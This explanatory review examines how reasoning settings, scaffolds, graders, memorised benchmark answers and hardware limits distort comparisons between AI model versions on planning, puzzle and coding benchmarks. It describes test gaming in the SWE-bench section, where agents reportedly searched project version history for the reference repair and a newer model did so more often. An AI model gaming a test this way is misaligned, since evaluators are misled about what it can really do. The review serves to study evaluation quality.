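| Low | 85 | 92 |
| Medium | 91 | 96 |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 used about 90 tokens per maze, compared with about 1,450 at low effort. It could read the pictures at both settings. Without reasoning, it solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, but only 1 of 15 mazes where walls covered a quarter of the grid. Switching from no reasoning to low effort raised GPT-5.4's score by 73 points, while moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 with the reasoning setting held fixed raised the score by 3 to 7 points.

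Extra tokens help some models more than others. GPT-4 gained little on Blocksworld from writing out its reasoning. Reasoning models also need the tokens, but they have learned to use them. Training and token use together therefore best explain the rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, and the planning study can't separate their effects. Pre-training may also have changed, since GPT-5's training data extends to September 2024 and GPT-4.1's only to June.

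### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This might teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, in which case the training would be a form of elicitation.

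*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view. It compares base models with the same models after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models do better when k is small, such as 1, but the base models overtake them when k is large. The study also finds that the base models could already generate the reasoning that the trained models use, and concludes that a trained model's abilities are bounded by those of its base model.

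A made-up case shows how the lines can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and a second in 1%, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the base model 15.5%. With 500 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model, though more reliable on the first, never solves the second.

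Many attempts also give a model many chances to be right by accident. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a small whole number, a base model may reach it through faulty reasoning, and pass@k then overstates what the model can do. This is less of a problem in programming, where code has to pass tests, and the study found the same pattern there.

The result may also depend on how much training the models had. A short period of reinforcement learning can mostly reinforce what a model already does, because the model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward it. Longer training could build on those first successes and reach solutions that the base model would practically never produce. The early-2025 comparison doesn't show what happens with far more training. The study also finds that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can add new ways of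 reasoning, so the ceiling it describes applies to reinforcement learning but not to every kind of later training.

The larger disagreement is about how many attempts a model should be allowed. Corrêa and colleagues report that the reasoning models wrote several valid plans with more than 500 actions. A model that gets each action right 99% of the time would need about 150 attempts, on average, to write a correct 500-action plan. At 95%, it would need more than 100 billion. It could in principle write the plan at either rate, but at 95% nobody could run it enough times to get one. Training that raises the success rate from one in 100 billion to one in two adds a capability if a capability is what a model can do in a reasonable number of attempts. If any nonzero chance is enough, almost nothing counts as new, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every text.

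Planning results suggest a real gain but don't prove it. On PlanBench's disguised problems, o1-preview did far better in one attempt than GPT-4 did in 25 attempts with a reliable checker. But 25 is small compared with the number of attempts at which base models overtake the models trained from them, and GPT-4 isn't known to be o1-preview's base model. DeepSeek has released both R1 and its base model, so researchers could run both many times on the smaller disguised tasks and use VAL to count the valid plans. This would also answer the objection about accidental successes, because a correct plan of 30 actions is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

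### GPT-5.4 with a planner and without one

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, let a language model use a classical planner instead of writing the plan itself. Their system works in five steps:

1. An orchestrator, which is a prompted language model, turns a description in ordinary English into a structured summary of the task.
2. It writes a PDDL domain and problem from the summary.
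3. A classical planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan.
4. If something goes wrong, the orchestrator reads the error messages and calls a specialised agent, for example one that repairs PDDL syntax. The system allows up to four rounds.
5. Another agent translates the finished plan back into English.

The researchers compared this system with the bare model, which receives the English description and writes the plan directly. They ran each three times on 50 problems from each of four PlanBench sets:

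| PlanBench set | GPT-5.4, bare | GPT-5.4, system | Gemini 3 Flash, bare | Gemini 3 Flash, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The system raises GPT-5.4's average from 28% to 97.5% but does not improve Gemini 3 Flash's. Taken at face value, the scores without the system would make GPT-5.4 far worse than Gemini 3 Flash and worse than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model that averaged 76.6% on these sets without the system. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-5.4 would trail o1-preview, which scored 52.8% in 2024 on a different sample with a different grader.

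Reasoning effort is the likely reason. La Malfa and colleagues don't state which effort they used for the bare model, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives "none" as the default. If they kept the default, GPT-5.4 wrote its plans without any reasoning tokens. The maze results fit this explanation, since the same model solved 12 mazes without reasoning and 85 at low effort. OpenAI recommends "none" as a starting point for developers moving from GPT-4.1, and "medium" or "high" for those moving from its reasoning model o3.

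Default settings can mislead when comparing versions. GPT-5's lowest reasoning effort is "minimal", while OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* page lists "none" as that model's default. A tester who runs GPT-5 and a later version with the same code, leaving the effort unset, may be comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't. Finding out how much of GPT-5.4's 70-point gain comes from the system would require running the bare model again at medium effort.

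GPT-5 mini graded each plan against a reference answer, which adds some noise but can't account for the gap. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the bare model's scores on the PlanBench sets varied by 6 to 10 points. Grading against a single reference might also reject valid alternatives, but GPT-5 mini accepted about 97% of the plans that Gemini 3 Flash wrote without help.

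The perfect scores show that GPT-5.4 can describe a planning problem correctly in PDDL when it has error messages to learn from. They are weak evidence of its own ability to search for a plan, because Fast Downward did the searching. That may not matter to someone who only needs working plans. The system doesn't help reliably, though. On hard Sokoban tasks, it raised GPT-5 mini's score from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%.

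Even choosing which agent to call next seems to require little of a frontier model's ability. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompted orchestrator with a small model running on a single graphics processor. They trained it on 12,000 to 15,000 decisions, mostly from runs in which GPT-5 mini had chosen the agents and the validator had accepted the final plan. Across 11 domains, the small model did at least as well as GPT-5 mini as an orchestrator and came within 3 points of Gemini 3 Flash. Orchestration cost 0.4 cents per task, compared with 18 cents using GPT-5 mini.

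La Malfa and colleagues also tested trip planning, where the model has to fit stays in several cities around the available flights. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 5.3%, and the system helped neither. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but the researchers read the plans and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini count it only for the departure city. GPT-5.4 probably does the same. If so, most of the 93-point gap comes from a difference in how days are counted. Stating the rule in the prompt would be an easy way to check.

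## Puzzles that need long answers

The longest planning-competition plans would not have fitted into a single GPT-3.5 reply. In 2025, researchers argued over whether reasoning models fail long puzzles for a similar reason. The argument began in June, when Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that the accuracy of every reasoning model they tested fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. They saw this as a sign of fundamental limits. Critics replied that some of the puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write, and that others had no solution.

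### Four puzzles and two pairs of models

The study used four puzzles that become harder as one adds pieces:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: red and blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and have to change sides without moving backwards.
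- River Crossing: actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: restack blocks, much as in PlanBench's Blocksworld.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Both versions in a pair come from the same underlying model, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Each version made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed each list of moves and accepted any that followed the rules and reached the goal.

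Shojaee and colleagues found that on the smallest puzzles, the standard versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero or close to it on the largest.

Because the reasoning versions write much more, the researchers also compared the pairs by pass@k at equal token budgets, which gives the standard version several short attempts for each long one. The standard versions then matched the reasoning versions on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions kept their lead, even though pass@k favours the standard versions by assuming that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Within the budgets tested, reasoning training therefore improved results on these puzzles by more than extra attempts did.

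Two other results made the researchers suspect a fundamental limit. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

### How long a full answer is

To solve Tower of Hanoi with n disks, one moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the work, and the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens:

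| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Even the 12-disk list may not fit, because reasoning counts toward the same limit and the prompt required a complete list of moves for each solution the models explored. A model that wrote the 12-disk list once in its reasoning and again in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. Like a step limit in an agent task, the output limit causes unfinished work to count as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks from the revised version of their study.

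But the limit can't explain the collapse, which began at 7 or 8 disks. The 8-disk list would fit into 64,000 tokens 25 times. Lawsen's comment acknowledges this. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, according to the technology site The Decoder. Some of its other objections are still valid.

### Puzzles with no solution

Some puzzles in the River Crossing test had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) explains that n pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three in all the larger puzzles, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible.

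Lawsen argues that the models lost points for correctly recognising that the puzzle was unsolvable. That may be too generous to them, since o1-preview failed to recognise most of the unsolvable problems on PlanBench. Either way, a zero on an unsolvable puzzle is not evidence about planning ability.

The revised study covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It maintains that its conclusion still holds, because most of the models it tested already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. But those failures may reflect a weakness of those models. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four.

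The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. Two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is over. That takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where the solution is far shorter but very few sequences of crossings work. The model can evidently produce a long answer when the same simple step repeats throughout.

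### Abbreviated answers and programs

A model may also stop before it reaches its limit. Lawsen cites a Tower of Hanoi reply that broke off, with a note that the pattern continues, to keep the answer short. A simulator that replays the moves marks such a reply wrong, just as it would a reply with an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues filtered out replies that weren't in the requested format, but a correctly formatted list that ended too early could still have passed.

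Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the 15-disk solution. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models can produce the procedure, but not that they can follow it for hundreds of steps, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that they could have reproduced from training data.

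Gary Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, compares a model that uses a program to a student using software in an integration exam. The software gives the right answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model without its tools when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Writing a program is the more relevant test for someone choosing between two model versions for an agent with a code interpreter. Listing the moves tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without help, which matters when no program exists for the task.

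### Errors far below the limit

The position of the first wrong move is strong evidence that output length was not the main cause of the failures. A reply that merely stopped early would contain no wrong moves, but the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks.

Two replications support this. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, reran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on up to 8 disks. No reply reached the 30,000-token limit, but success still fell to nearly zero. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, and started each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks, and it used fewer tokens per request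 at those sizes.

But, as with long competition plans, a small constant error rate per move is enough to produce such a steep fall. Each extra disk then roughly squares the chance of solving the whole puzzle, so a success rate of 80% falls to 64% with one more disk, then to 41%, 17% and 3% as more are added.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports results much like this. The study tested six reasoning models on 30 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of each size. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical model that gets 0.3% of its moves wrong, whatever the size of the puzzle. The published accuracies are approximate, since several don't correspond to a whole number of puzzles out of 30.

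| Disks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o4-mini | 0.3% of moves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 96% | 95% | 83% |
| 7 | 74% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| 8 | 41% | 55% | 61% | 46% |
| 10 | 8% | 16% | 22% | 5% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the idea more directly. It asks models for only the first part of a 10-disk solution and varies how many moves they have to write. The disks have shuffled labels, so a memorised list of moves would not help. Accuracy falls as the number of moves grows, as expected if small random errors accumulate.

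The error rate isn't entirely constant, though. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10 disks. R1 still failed with 8 disks when they ran it at temperature 0, so the mistakes don't come only from unlucky sampling. At some steps, the model's most probable next token is wrong.

Accumulated slips would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help on Tower of Hanoi, where the models already had the right method. The same test on Checker Jumping is weak evidence because the pseudocode in that prompt tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution.

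### Giving up or getting it wrong

Igbinedion and colleagues separated two kinds of failure. In one, the reasoning states that the answer would be too long to write out. In the other, the model attempts the puzzle and gets it wrong. Other language models read the reasoning and sorted the failures:

| Model | Share of failures with a complaint about length |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
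| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

In a check against human readers, the automatic method wrongly flagged 21% of the traces that had no such complaint, so the lowest shares may be mostly errors. Some of the complaints were justified. The prompt required a full sentence for each move, which takes Claude about 25 tokens, so a 12-disk solution would need about 102,000 tokens, over Claude's limit of 64,000.

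The researchers conclude that models often abandon puzzles they could solve. Results from the two Claude versions suggest that this was less common than the table implies. Based on the shares and the approximate accuracies, Sonnet 3.7 failed about 86 of the 270 puzzles and gave up on about 63 of those, while Sonnet 4.5 failed about 75 and gave up on about 8. Sonnet 4.5 abandoned about 55 fewer puzzles but solved only about 11 more, so it must have attempted most of those 55 and got them wrong.

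A training experiment in the same study supports this. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no complaints about length. On 7-disk puzzles, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from 1 to 2 out of 30. On 5-disk puzzles, the number solved rose from 23 to 25. How often models give up differs greatly between versions, but in these tests they would mostly have failed the puzzles they gave up on anyway.

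### One move at a time

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) removed both the long answer and the need to find a strategy by putting the optimal strategy in the prompt and asking for one move per call, showing the model only the current position. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was then at most 8% on any step. When errors are this rare, a vote among several calls usually corrects them. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), whose method Pushkin and Abbé build on, used such votes to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi task without a mistake.

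Su and colleagues had also let models make one move at a time, through a tool that reported the new position, but the models did worse this way than when writing the whole list of moves. They kept returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. These models had no strategy in the prompt and saw the full history of their moves, and each result comes from a single run. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which change made one-move calls work.

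Checker Jumping was harder for Pushkin and Abbé's models because the errors clustered on a few positions. With 12 or more checkers on each side, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at some steps, so voting doesn't correct the mistake. Usually the model had chosen the right move but miscopied the board, for example by leaving out one "R" in a long row of Rs. Numbering the checkers might prevent this, though the researchers didn't test it.

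Their solution has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the single-move calls disagree, and takes a vote among overlapping predictions. With this scaffold, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers on each side and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. Even at low reasoning effort, solving a puzzle with 17 checkers took about 43 million tokens, or 135,000 per move.

The models in the Apple study began to fail at about 4 checkers on each side, or 24 moves. The difference between 24 and 323 moves doesn't measure progress between versions, because GPT-5.2 also had the strategy and a much more elaborate scaffold. The planning-competition study, in which reasoning models wrote valid plans of more than 500 actions, is better evidence that newer models can produce long solutions unaided.

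### Which claims stand

The finding that reasoning versions do better on medium-sized puzzles holds up. It is the study's most useful result for comparing versions, because each pair shares an underlying model and the lead remains when both versions have the same token budget. The steep fall in accuracy at around 8 disks is also real for the models of early 2025, and neither output limits nor models giving up explains most of it. Marcus concludes from this fall that a model that succeeds at one size may fail at the next, so users have to test the sizes they need.

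The evidence for a fundamental limit on reasoning is much weaker. Small errors that build up over hundreds of moves can produce the same curve, and the point where accuracy collapses depends on the model, the notation and the scaffold. The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* adds that many weaknesses identified in earlier critical papers have become less severe as models have got larger.

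The drop in reasoning effort on the hardest puzzles may also have more than one cause. Some models stopped because the answer was too long, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced its reasoning effort even when it had to write only a few moves. In Shojaee and colleagues' third regime, both versions score zero, so this floor effect can't show which version was better.

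## One model in several scaffolds

Taking one move at a time and voting on each move are features of a scaffold, and in programming the scaffold can matter as much as the model. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, whose tasks are based on issues that developers resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and edits the files to fix the fault. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

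### GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and an easier subset, SWE-bench Lite, has 300. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on Lite, depending on the scaffold. The lowest score came from an early scaffold that searched for relevant files, put them in the prompt and had the model write the whole repair in one reply. The highest came from CodeR, which divides the work among several agents. The difference of 25.6 points is about nine standard errors on 300 tasks. A little of it may come from differences between GPT-4 snapshots, since the leaderboard results came from different teams.

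OpenAI ran GPT-4o once in each of several open-source scaffolds. The best of them, Agentless, solved 16% of the full benchmark. SWE-agent, another scaffold, had solved 12.47% of the same tasks with GPT-4 in March 2024. Both the model and the scaffold changed between these two results, yet the difference of 3.5 points is only about a seventh of the spread in GPT-4's scores across scaffolds on Lite. This comparison is rough because Lite and the full benchmark differ in difficulty. Even so, a reader who saw only one score for each model could easily have mistaken a better scaffold for a better model.

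The choice of tasks also affected scores. To create SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct repair. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the new set, twice its score on the full benchmark. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if many of the discarded tasks were impossible.

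### A common scaffold for every model

To compare models rather than agents, the benchmark's developers run them all in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model a command line and no other tools. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, listed these results for the same scaffold on September 1, 2026:

| Model | Tasks solved |
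|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% |

The first- and third-place models are four tasks apart, which is less than one standard error. With the scaffold fixed, the benchmark no longer separates the leading models, and Vals AI has archived it.

A common scaffold also changes over time. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent reads the action from the model's text, while version 2 uses structured tool calls, and SWE-bench warns that scores from the two aren't necessarily comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that the research organisation made a major upgrade to its own common scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, after which scores rose significantly. Epoch reran key models because otherwise a model tested in March would have had an advantage over one tested in January.

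Newer models' scores still depend on the scaffold. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. Both effects are much larger than the gaps at the top of the Vals AI table.

### Flawed tests and remembered repairs

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other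 name fails.

The second reason is that the tasks come from public code that developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three reproduced details of some repairs. Gemini reproduced details of one task's description and the exact change to the code, with line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

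These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have appeared around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. A human expert on that software might have known this too, so the model wasn't necessarily remembering the benchmark, but the example shows how knowledge from training can make up for a vague task description.

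Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Remembered details could account for the whole rise only if the earlier leader had solved almost none of the 31, which is unlikely. Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had found to be flawed, unless someone had corrected the tests in the meantime. It may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered them.

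One of SWE-bench's creators replied on Hacker News that every benchmark eventually saturates and that models below the top score at the time, 93.9%, still had room to improve. Another commenter objected that saturation wasn't OpenAI's complaint. Exposure to the benchmark's repairs during training is a more serious problem than saturation when comparing versions, because a newer version may have memorized more of them.

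An agent with a command line can also find the solution during the test by searching the project's version history, which may contain the later repair. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, with the history hidden and most network access blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 9.1, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 7.5. In the standard setup, leaks would therefore raise Opus 4.8's score by at least 8 points more than Opus 4.6's, because the newer model exploited them more often. Finding leaks takes some skill, but a different one from repairing software.

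OpenAI had recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct repairs and others accepted incomplete ones, so the flaws can move a score in either direction.

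Flawed tasks don't necessarily change a ranking much, though. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means the same order). A test that no agent can pass lowers every score by a similar amount. Remembered repairs and leaks distort comparisons more because they help some versions more than others.

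### Fifteen customer-service tasks

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the notation S(m, c, j) for a score that depends on model, scaffold and grader, tested the effect of the scaffold on τ-bench. The benchmark's software comes with four scaffolds. "Tool-calling" uses structured calls, "act" has the model write actions as text, "react" adds written reasoning before each action, and "few-shot" includes worked examples in the prompt. The researchers ran three models once on the same 15 retail tasks in each scaffold and changed only the scaffold setting:

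| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| React | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o solved 10 tasks with tool-calling and 6 with react. It tied with Sonnet for first place in one scaffold and came last in another.

Fifteen tasks are too few to establish much about any single pair of scores. A score of 0.667 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o's result differed between tool-calling and react on eight tasks, and tool-calling did better on six of them. A fair coin tossed eight times gives a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Sonnet's score with tool-calling also rose from 0.733 to 0.867 in a repeat run with nothing changed, and that rise is half as large as GPT-4o's drop from tool-calling to react.

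The pattern across models is somewhat stronger. React came last for all three, and if the scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last three times in only about 1 case in 16. Comparing each model's best scaffold with its worst and pooling the results gives 15 changes in one direction and 5 in the other. Chance produces a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, but this figure overstates the evidence because it counts the same 15 tasks three times and compares scaffolds picked after their scores were known. The results suggest that react is a poor scaffold for these tasks, but they don't establish which model is best in any scaffold. Zhu and colleagues' new scaffold, which more than halved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks, is better evidence of a large effect.

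### A script that nearly matched the leading agents

Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them had built. The agent has to download records one page at a time from a simulated database of trade statistics. The database sometimes returns errors, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. The agent must retry failed requests, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records with a short report and a log.

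On the original leaderboard, agents based on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The scores were close because the scaffold retried requests, fetched each page of results, cleaned the records and submitted them. The model only supplied a few values, such as which query to run.

The grader had a separate fault. It checked whether the submission had the right form and agreed with the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the true ones. It gave a correct set of records and an invented set the same score, 0.987 out of 1, and gave an empty file with a tidy report 0.648.

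The researchers then removed each fault separately and both together. In their bare scaffold, the model makes all the decisions and writes out the cleaned records itself. Their new grader compares the submission with the true records using the F₁ score. If P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted, then

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

An agent that submits only correct records but misses a third of them has P = 1 and R = 0.67, and scores 0.80. Seven models attempted one task five times in each scaffold, and both graders scored every attempt. In the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so no grader could have told them apart. Each scored 0.987 with the original grader and a perfect 1.000 with the new one. In the bare scaffold, their scores differed:

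| Model in the bare scaffold | Original grader | F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Here the original grader gives the models different scores, but the scores are wrong. It scores Sonnet 18 points higher than GPT-5, although both submitted perfect records, and gives Llama more than half the marks for records that were all wrong or missing.

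With both faults removed, the scores of eight models on five tasks ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 scored 0.930 and GPT-4o 0.805. Nearly all of that gap comes from the task with duplicate records, on which GPT-5 scored 1.0 and GPT-4o 0.4.

The gap reflects how well the models recover from a misleading error message, not how they handle the duplicates. GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0, but the pages start at 1. The database rejected the request with a message that marked it as worth retrying. In a rerun of 30 attempts, GPT-4o tried page 1 in 14 and submitted a perfect set of records each time. In the other 16, it repeated the request for page 0 four to nine times and gave up. This is a real difference in behaviour, but a clearer message might have removed most of it.

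When the scaffold handled the paging and the final file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. In the bare scaffold it downloaded records but submitted an empty file, and scored zero. Few real products would make a model copy out a table by hand, so the zero is weak evidence of whether Llama could collect data in a sensible scaffold. The researchers excluded one task for a similar reason. It required about 40,500 tokens of output (750 records at about 54 tokens each), but the models could write only 6,000 or 12,000.

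### When a score can identify a model

Zhang and colleagues state two propositions about such cases. The first says when scores carry no information about the model. If the scaffold c₀ makes every decision that affects the result, and the grader j₀ looks only at the form of the submission and the agent's own report, then

S(m₁, c₀, j₀) = S(m₂, c₀, j₀)

for any two models m₁ and m₂ that fill in the blanks equivalently. No calculation on these scores can reveal a property of either model.

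The second proposition gives conditions under which scores do carry information. Suppose the model makes every important decision, and the grader gives a strictly higher score whenever the work is truly better. Then, if both models face the same simulated conditions,

S(m₁, c, j) ≠ S(m₂, c, j)

means that the two models behaved differently.

Both propositions follow almost directly from their assumptions, so the practical work lies in checking whether a benchmark meets them. The paper proposes a test. If D_claimed is the set of decisions that a benchmark claims to measure, and D_model is the set that its scaffold leaves to the model, then the claim requires

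D_claimed ⊆ D_model

The models must also vary in what they decide, and the decision must affect the result. In a version of ComtradeBench where the model only chose whether to retry or skip a failed page, no model chose to skip in 120 attempts. That version therefore couldn't measure how well the models make this choice.

The second proposition is about behaviour, so it is a weaker claim than one about capability, and a model's behaviour can also vary between runs. GPT-4o's 30 attempts began with identical prompts and the same rejected request, yet 14 succeeded and 16 failed. Two runs of the same model could therefore differ, so only averages over many runs support a conclusion about two models.

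Most benchmarks lie between the two extremes. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nine and found that only their own had a grader that checked only form. The grader in τ-bench checks the final state of the database, and it gave no credit when the researchers corrupted a single entry. The scaffold is a more common problem than the grader, because even benchmarks with sound graders usually don't control it.

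### Memory limits and other effects of the machine

Two agents with the same model and scaffold can score differently because of the computers they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tests one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit.

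| Resources | Attempts lost to machine errors | Success rate compared with strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

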